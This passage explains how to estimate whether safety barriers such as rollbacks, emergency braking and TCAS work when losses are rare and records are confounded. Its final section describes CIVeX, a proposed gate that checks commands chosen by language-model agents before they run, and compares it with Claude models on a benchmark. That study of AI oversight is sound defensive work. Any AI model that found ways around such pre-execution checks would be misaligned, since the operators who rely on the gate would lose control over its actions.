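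Paiva and Tewari (2022), in *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, describe the same difficulty at industrial sites, where the work, the workforce and people's habits all change, partly because of earlier safety measures. They add that a site's history contains few injuries and is only one of many ways events could have gone.

### Losses too rare to count

Suppose operators have shed traffic in 60 incidents and no payment has gone missing. If p is the probability of loss when they shed traffic, the chance of 60 incidents without a loss is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

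(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

A record of 60 demands without a loss is therefore compatible with a loss in about one demand out of 20. For n demands without a loss, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 demands without a loss, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The formula assumes that the demands are independent and that p stays the same, so 60 demands from one bad week, or from several versions of the system, are weaker evidence.

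An intervention with no recorded losses can have weaker evidence of effectiveness than one with some. If shedding has no losses in 20 demands, the upper limit on its loss rate is 13.9%, while a rollback with one loss in 60 demands has an upper limit of 7.7%. Ranking by observed loss rate would put shedding first, even though there is much less evidence for it.

These limits describe how often losses occur when operators use the barrier, not how many losses it prevents. If only 2% of incidents would end in loss without any action, there is a 30% chance of seeing no losses in 60 incidents even if the barrier is useless.

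Because losses are so rare, teams often judge their improvements by average recovery time, which they can calculate from every incident. This average is a poor guide too, because recovery times vary so much. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, Davidovič simulated improvements that always shortened incidents and compared the averages. The average recovery time still appeared to get worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations for three companies, according to *What are MTTx metrics good for*, an article by the software vendor Blameless.

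Measuring a barrier's effect on rare losses directly takes a very large number of incidents. If a barrier halves the probability of loss from 2% to 1%, an analyst needs about 2,300 incidents with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A bank with one incident per week would need almost 90 years to collect that many. Paiva and Tewari conclude that controlled trials of safety methods at industrial sites would take far too long, and they consider it irresponsible to expose workers to a possibly inferior method in the meantime.

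## Study designs that recover the effect

A bank cannot wait 90 years for a controlled trial, but several study designs let it compare incidents that had a barrier with similar incidents that did not. Each design depends on an assumption that the bank cannot fully check with the study's own data.

### Adjusting for what the operators knew

The easiest design is to adjust for severity, which corrected the raw comparison of the 1,000 invented incidents. It works only if the log contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

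A bank can make that assumption more plausible by changing what it logs. If the rollback tool requires a severity grade before it runs, the grade cannot depend on whether the rollback worked. The on-call software must also require a grade when operators decide against a rollback, so that the comparison incidents have one. It helps to record the reason for each decision too. If "settlement partner unstable" appears often, it may be a confounder that needs its own entry.

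Even then, the logs may omit an important cause, or there may be no comparable incidents without the barrier. A large study of car safety had to deal with both problems.

### Crashes that the barrier cannot prevent

Automatic emergency braking detects a vehicle ahead and applies the brakes if a collision is about to happen. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, linked the equipment records of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) estimates that the system prevents 49% of crashes in which a vehicle hits the one in front (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

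Police reports don't include crashes that were avoided or show how far each car drove, so PARTS needed another way to measure how often equipped and unequipped cars were at risk. It counted the two-vehicle crashes in which the car was hit from behind. A car's own emergency braking should have little influence on the driver behind it, so these crashes roughly indicate how much time a group of cars spends in traffic. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

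| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with the system | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Cars without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The odds ratio is 0.316 / 0.756 = 0.42, which would mean a 58% reduction. Part of that reduction comes from other differences between the two groups. It shrinks to 49% when PARTS adjusts for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type and model year, among other things.

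Nearly every car from model year 2020 onwards has the system, so there are few unequipped cars to compare them with. PARTS assumes that the trend across the 2015–2019 models continued and subtracts it. PARTS acknowledges that its estimates for newer cars will be inaccurate if the trend changed.

The method also assumes that emergency braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind, but a car that brakes suddenly might surprise the driver following it. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tests this assumption with mileage data from 8.6 million vehicles. Equipped cars were hit from behind 6% less often per mile, with an interval from 1% to 10%. Because the method uses these crashes as its comparison, it slightly underestimates the system's benefit. It gave a reduction of 48%, while counting crashes per mile gave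 50% for the same vehicles. Correcting the 48% for the difference in comparison crashes gives 1 − 0.52 × 0.94, or about 51%. The mileage data did not include drivers' ages or the weather, so this check could not adjust for them.

These figures describe cars built with the system, whether or not it was switched on. In terms of the gateway, they are closer to the effect of commanding a barrier than to that of a working one. The difference probably matters more for lane-keeping systems, which drivers often turn off. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane reduced single-vehicle road departures by only 5%.

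The newest report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examines the kinds of crashes in which equipped cars appear more often than expected. For emergency braking, these were crashes with older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. PARTS presents the patterns as associations that might reflect weaker performance or unmeasured confounders. They help engineers decide what to investigate but do not replace the 49% estimate.

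When a barrier's successes leave no record, as with a canary release, a bank could compare the incidents the barrier is meant to prevent with incidents it doesn't affect. Hardware failures can serve as the comparison because they have nothing to do with faulty changes. If services with a canary had 60 release incidents and 200 hardware incidents, and services without one had 150 and 250, the odds ratio would be (60 / 200) / (150 / 250) = 0.5. This ratio would understate the benefit if the teams that use canaries also replace their hardware sooner, and overstate it if those teams write better code.

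### Either side of a trigger limit

An automatic trigger removes overlap between incidents with and without the action, but incidents just below and just above the limit can still be compared. With the program that rolls back whenever more than 5% of requests fail, an incident at 4.9% should be almost the same as one at 5.1%, except that only the second gets a rollback. Comparing such incidents is called a regression discontinuity design.

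The analyst fits one line to the loss rates below the limit and another to those above it, extends both to the 5% limit, and measures the gap between them there. In the earlier example, the loss rate below the limit was twice the error rate, so the first line reaches 10% at the limit. If the loss rate above the limit is 10% at an error rate of 6%, 12% at 7% and 14% at 8%, the second line reaches 8%. A rollback therefore prevents 2 losses per 100 incidents at the limit.

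The design assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 5%. If crossing 5% also pages a senior engineer, the gap measures the combined effect of the rollback and the engineer. Staff who know the limit may also affect which side of it an incident falls on, for instance by restarting a client that produces many errors.

Medicine has many such limits. American doctors classify newborns under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, which often means more intensive care. In 2010, the economist Douglas Almond and three co-authors found that babies just under the limit were about one percentage point less likely to die within a year than babies just over it, whose mortality was 5.5%. Lighter babies normally do worse, so this points to a benefit from the extra care. A year later, Alan Barreca and colleagues showed that the estimate changed a lot when they left out the babies closest to the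 limit. Hospitals often round weights, so many babies were recorded at exactly 1,500 grams, and those babies may differ from the rest.

For the gateway, the result applies only near a 5% error rate, so operators cannot use it to judge what a rollback achieves at 8%, where the need is greater. The design also needs about 3,200 incidents on each side of the limit, all close to it, for an 80% chance of distinguishing a loss rate of 8% from one of 10%. A large cloud provider might have that many, but a bank would have to study a more common outcome, such as how long the queue stayed critical.

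### Letting chance decide

The program could also draw its limit at random for each incident, say between 4% and 6%. Half of the incidents with a 5% error rate would then get a rollback, and because chance alone decides which ones, there is no confounder to adjust for. The randomised adrenaline trial shows the value of randomising, since it found a small benefit where the raw ambulance records had suggested harm.

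Randomising adds the least cost when operators don't know which action is better. In the earlier cost comparison, rollback and traffic shedding were only 0.1 units apart. Tossing a coin between them would add an average of 0.05 units per incident compared with always rolling back, and each toss would provide an unbiased observation. The analyst has to keep every incident in its assigned group, even if the operators overruled the coin. Moving it to the other group would let their judgement of severity bias the comparison again.

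A staged release can also recover the effect of a new barrier. In one version of the retry-policy example from *Causal Software Engineering*, the team enables the policy for only 10% of requests in one region. Comparing those requests with another region, or with the day before, would still mix the policy's effect with the effects of the added servers and the shifted traffic. If the team picks the 10% at random from the region's requests, both groups share the added servers and the lighter traffic.

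The same paper suggests expanding a release only if the worst plausible increase in errors stays within an agreed budget. Say the budget is 0.1 percentage points, and the new version fails on 60 of 20,000 requests while the old one fails on 50 of 20,000. The estimated increase is 0.05 points, but the upper 95% limit is 0.14, so the team should wait. With four times as many requests and the same failure rates, the limit falls to 0.093 and the release can continue. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they usually come in bursts, so the true limits are wider.

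Staged releases fail when the two groups affect each other. If the new policy halves the retries from a tenth of the clients, the shared queue gets shorter for everybody. Latency then improves equally in both groups, so comparing them misses the improvement. The team could randomise whole regions or hours instead, but it would have far fewer units to compare.

Fault injection lets engineers test a barrier without waiting for incidents. They cause the same fault twice in a test copy of the system, once with the barrier and once without. Dai and colleagues similarly reset their copy to try several repairs on each injected fault. However, engineers can inject only the faults they think of, at a scale they can manage. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes a similar limit in test flights. The developers of a new system flew 279 scripted encounters in which the aircraft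 had to stay safely apart. The flights exposed performance problems and helped to correct the simulations, but they could not show how many collisions the system would prevent.

### Before and after, with a correction

Sometimes a bank installs a barrier only on its worst services, and the only comparison available is with the same services beforehand. The analyst then has to estimate how many incidents each service would have had without the barrier. An empirical Bayes estimate does this by combining the service's own count x with the average μ of similar services:

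expected incidents = w × μ + (1 − w) × x, with w = μ / (μ + v).

Here, v is the variance of the services' true incident rates. If services differed only by chance, the variance of their counts would roughly equal μ, so the analyst can estimate v by subtracting μ from the observed variance. In the earlier example of 100 identical services, v is 0 and each service's expected number of incidents is 2, however many it has just had.

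Suppose instead that the average is 2 and the counts have a variance of 3, so v is 1 and w is two-thirds. For a service with 5 incidents last quarter, the expected number next quarter is 3. If the service has 2 after the barrier is installed, the raw reduction is 60% and the corrected reduction is 33%. If incidents at similar services also fell by 10%, the expected number is 2.7 and the corrected reduction is 26%.

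This design depends on choosing the right similar services. If the bank selected this service because its code was known to be fragile, similar services might average 3 incidents. The expected number would then be 3.5 incidents, and the reduction before the trend correction would be 43%. The same question arose with British speed cameras, where the RAC Foundation thought the correction had gone too far.

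### Replaying encounters with and without the barrier

Mid-air collisions are too rare to study with any of these methods, so aviation engineers simulate the same encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system, and change nothing else. The deployed system, TCAS II, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, in the last minute, tells them to climb, descend or level off.

The target event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision. The standard measure is the ratio of the risk with the system to the risk without it in the same encounters.

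The encounters come from Bayesian networks that model how aircraft move relative to each other. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted one such network to 5.8 million encounters that 180 radars recorded over 90 days. Because near collisions are rare even in simulation, engineers use importance sampling, in which they draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each a smaller weight.

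Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is of a dangerous type, and that one in 1,000 of those leads to a near collision. The overall probability of a near collision is then one in a million, so 100,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain none. If half of the simulations are instead of the dangerous type, about 50 will end in a near collision. Each of these has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100,000, which is again one in a million.

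Simulations like these compared TCAS II with its successor, ACAS Xa. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports 17% to 54% fewer near collisions with ACAS Xa on large sets of encounters. That is a risk ratio between 0.46 and 0.83 relative to TCAS II, rather than to no system.

The results rely heavily on the simulated pilots. The usual model assumes that they begin to respond five seconds after the first instruction, with a fixed acceleration. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), from the Netherlands' aerospace research centre, cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters near large US airports, in which pilots followed an initial instruction to climb or descend only 62% of the time. Validation studies usually allow for this with a weighted average:

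P(near collision) = R × P(both crews respond) + (1 − R) × P(one crew does not),

where R is the probability of a response and each P on the right is the probability of a near collision in that case. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds.

One recent validation study found ACAS Xa 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II if the pilots follow its instructions, and 47% safer if one crew does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that TCAS II has a risk ratio of 0.05 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Reducing these by 20% and 47% gives ACAS Xa risk ratios of 0.04 and 0.19.

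| Risk ratio against no system | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews always respond | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| R = 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

In this example, following the old system every time is safer than following the new one 62% of the time. The Dutch simulations are consistent with this pattern, since the risk from pilots who do not respond was much larger than the difference between the systems. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has studied a more direct remedy, connecting the system to the autopilot so that the aircraft responds by itself. Airbus already does this on some aircraft.

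The Dutch researchers also varied the sensor errors and the pilots' responses at random. The usual method often underestimated the probability of a near collision, and the error was larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. An analyst using it would therefore overstate the advantage of ACAS Xa.

Simulations need checking against real operations. During the development of ACAS Xa, airline pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months, and these flights showed that its traffic alerts and tracking needed changes.

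A bank could replay the traffic from a past incident to a copy of the gateway, with and without traffic shedding. The recorded traffic includes retries caused by the original outage, so the simulation should replay only the new requests and model how the clients react, just as aviation simulations have to model the pilots.

### What the records allow without any design

Even if nobody recorded severity and none of these designs is possible, the 1,000 incidents rule out some values for the effect of rollback. Let L₁ be the share of incidents that would end in loss if operators always rolled back, and L₀ the share if they never did. The effect is L₁ − L₀, which is negative if rollback prevents losses.

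Losses followed 103 of the 380 rollbacks and 92 of the 620 incidents without one. The ranges worked out in the previous section, which let every unknown outcome be either safe or a loss, put L₁ between 0.103 and 0.723 and L₀ between 0.092 and 0.472. Therefore

lowest effect = 0.103 − 0.472 = −0.369

highest effect = 0.723 − 0.092 = +0.631.

Both extremes are possible because the unknown outcomes in L₁ and L₀ belong to different incidents. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind.

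The interval is exactly 1 wide because the unknown shares, 0.62 and 0.38, add up to 1. It always contains zero, because any set of records is compatible with a barrier that made no difference in any incident. In that case, L₁ and L₀ would both equal the overall loss rate, here 0.195. Collecting more records of this kind would not narrow the interval.

Narrowing this range requires an assumption, such as that rollback never causes a loss. The 528 incidents that ended safely without a rollback would then also have ended safely with one. Only the 92 losses without a rollback could have ended differently, so L₁ is at most (103 + 92) / 1,000 = 0.195. The 103 incidents that ended in loss despite a rollback would also have ended in loss without one, so L₀ is at least (92 + 103) / 1,000 = 0.195. The effect is therefore at most 0.195 − 0.195 = 0. It could still be as low as −0.369, because every rollback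 that ended safely might have prevented a loss.

An analyst who reports that the data show no harm from rollback would be restating the assumption that there is none. That assumption is sometimes false, because a rollback at peak load can reduce capacity.

Another possible assumption is that operators tend to roll back the worse incidents. More precisely, if operators had taken the same action in every incident, whether rolling back or not, the incidents they actually rolled back would have had at least as high a loss rate as the others. L₁ is then at most 0.271, the loss rate observed after rollbacks, and L₀ is at least 0.148, the rate observed without one. The raw difference, +0.123, is therefore an upper limit on the harm from rolling back.

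| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.369 | +0.631 |
| Operators roll back the worse incidents | −0.369 | +0.123 |
| Rollback never causes a loss | −0.369 | 0 |

The true effect in the invented example, −0.095, lies inside all three intervals. To show a benefit without assuming it, the analyst needs information about the missing outcomes. If engineers who review the incidents are confident that at least 40% of those with a rollback would have ended in loss without one, L₀ is at least 0.092 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.244. If they also think that at most 15% of the others would have ended in loss with a rollback, L₁ is at most 0.103 + 0.62 × 0.15 = 0.196. Rollback then prevents at least 48 losses per 1,000 incidents. This conclusion depends on both judgements, which other engineers can examine and dispute.

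### Carrying an effect to another setting

A study may correctly measure an effect in tests or at one site, but the average effect may differ elsewhere if the mix of faults differs. In the invented example, a rollback prevents 20 losses per 100 severe faults and 5 per 100 minor ones. If 30% of faults are severe, it prevents an average of 9.5 losses per 100 faults. The average would be 14 at a bank where 60% are severe, and 6.5 in a test environment where 10% are severe.

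If the mix is the only difference, the analyst can reweight the results. Let P* stand for probabilities in the new setting:

P*(l | do(r)) = Σ P(l | do(r), s) × P*(s).

The first factor comes from the original study and the second from the new setting's records. This is the adjustment formula with different weights, and it has three requirements. The effect within each severity has to be the same in both settings. The original study has to include every severity that occurs in the new setting, so results from a drill with only minor faults cannot be reweighted to a setting that also has serious ones. Both settings have to measure severity in the same way.

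The modeller can use the graph to check the requirement that the effects are the same, by marking each variable whose probability table may differ between the settings. If only severity is marked, reweighting is enough. If the table for the loss differs, perhaps because the other bank's clients resend requests more aggressively, the modeller has to add a variable for that difference to the graph or measure the effect again in the new setting.

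PARTS estimates that emergency braking reduces these crashes by 52.3% for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35.3% for those over 74. In a region where the last three groups would cause 40%, 30% and 30% of these crashes without the system, the expected reduction is about 43%, not 49%. Similarly, aviation researchers build a separate encounter model from European radar data instead of relying on the American one.

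Results are harder to transfer when behaviour differs. A collision avoidance system tested with simulated pilots who always respond will prevent fewer collisions than expected if real pilots respond 62% of the time, so the analyst needs response rates from the place where the system will operate. Test results can still be informative. PARTS found that emergency braking prevented fewer crashes in car models that had failed the regulator's braking tests. However, models with no test results did better than average, for reasons PARTS could not determine.

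Software poses a further difficulty because the system changes with every release. *Causal Software Engineering* lists methods for carrying effect estimates from one version to the next as an open research problem. Until such methods exist, a bank that rebuilds its rollback tooling should treat the earlier success rate as if it had been measured at another site.

### Checking before a program acts

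Companies increasingly let software agents restart services and change databases by running commands that a language model chooses. Existing safeguards mostly check whether a command is well formed and permitted, not whether the available data are enough to determine its effect. *CIVeX* (Rovai, May 2026) proposes a program that makes this second check before the command runs.

CIVeX receives the proposed action, past records and a causal graph. It tests whether the graph makes the effect identifiable, either by adjusting for observed variables or through a mediator. It then gives one of four verdicts:

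- **Execute**, if the effect is identifiable, the lower end of its confidence interval is not below zero, and the cost is acceptable.
- **Reject**, if the effect is identifiable but fails one of the other two conditions.
- **Experiment**, if the effect is not identifiable but the action is cheap and reversible.
- **Abstain**, if the effect is not identifiable and the action is costly or irreversible.

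In Rovai's example, an agent wants to add an index to a database. The numbers of reads and writes affect both the decision and the time saved, and the records contain these counts. After adjustment, the estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds with a lower limit of 2.85, so the program executes the command. If the graph contained a hidden common cause, the program would experiment or abstain given the same records. A rollback whose severity nobody logged would be such a case.

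Rovai tested the program on 1,890 artificial cases from six kinds of work, including database changes, service restarts and cache operations. A simulator generated each case's records from equations with a known effect, so the correct decision was known. Each kind of action was harmful in roughly half of its cases, so no method could succeed by relying on the action's name. In 1,050 cases, hidden confounding was absent or moderate. In the other 840, Rovai made it strong enough for the records to point in the wrong direction.

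The table shows the share of all cases in which each method ran a harmful action, along with each method's average score. Methods gain points for running beneficial actions and refusing harmful ones, and lose points for running harmful actions and refusing beneficial ones.

| Method | Harmful, moderate | Score, moderate | Harmful, strong | Score, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
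| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| Policy gate that ignores the graph | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

CIVeX never executed a harmful action, and under strong confounding it had the best score except for the method that was given the answers. Under moderate confounding, it ran only about 60% of the beneficial actions, while the policy gate made no mistakes. A bank whose records are only moderately confounded would therefore miss some beneficial actions by switching from the policy gate to CIVeX. The two language models received the same graph and data, along with instructions to reason step by step. Both have been superseded, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

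Under strong confounding, CIVeX's whole advantage comes from the experiments. When Rovai disabled them, CIVeX abstained every time and scored 0.99. In the test, the simulator immediately supplied each experiment as an ideal randomised trial. Operators in the middle of a retry storm have no such trial, so CIVeX would abstain or request data that they cannot collect in time.

The zero errors are also weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. If the 1,890 cases were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.16%. But they came from only seven runs of the simulator, and Rovai recommends treating each run as one observation when generalising, which raises the limit to 43%. On a partly synthetic medical dataset, the program made 10 harmful decisions in 7,470.

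If the graph is correct, the records have overlap and the confidence limits are accurate, harmful executions are mathematically guaranteed to make up at most 5% of all proposals. Their share of executed proposals can be higher: if the program executes only 10% of proposals, half of those could be harmful within the guarantee.

Rovai tested one kind of error in the graph, labeling an observed confounder as hidden. CIVeX became more cautious. It still made no harmful decisions, but the share of cases in which it correctly executed an action fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. The opposite error, omitting a hidden confounder, is dangerous because CIVeX would treat the effect as identifiable, calculate a narrow interval around the wrong value, and execute the action. Rovai acknowledges that the program's safety depends on a correct graph and suggests that companies have experts draw it, test it against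 experimental data and monitor it for changes, but the paper doesn't build these safeguards.
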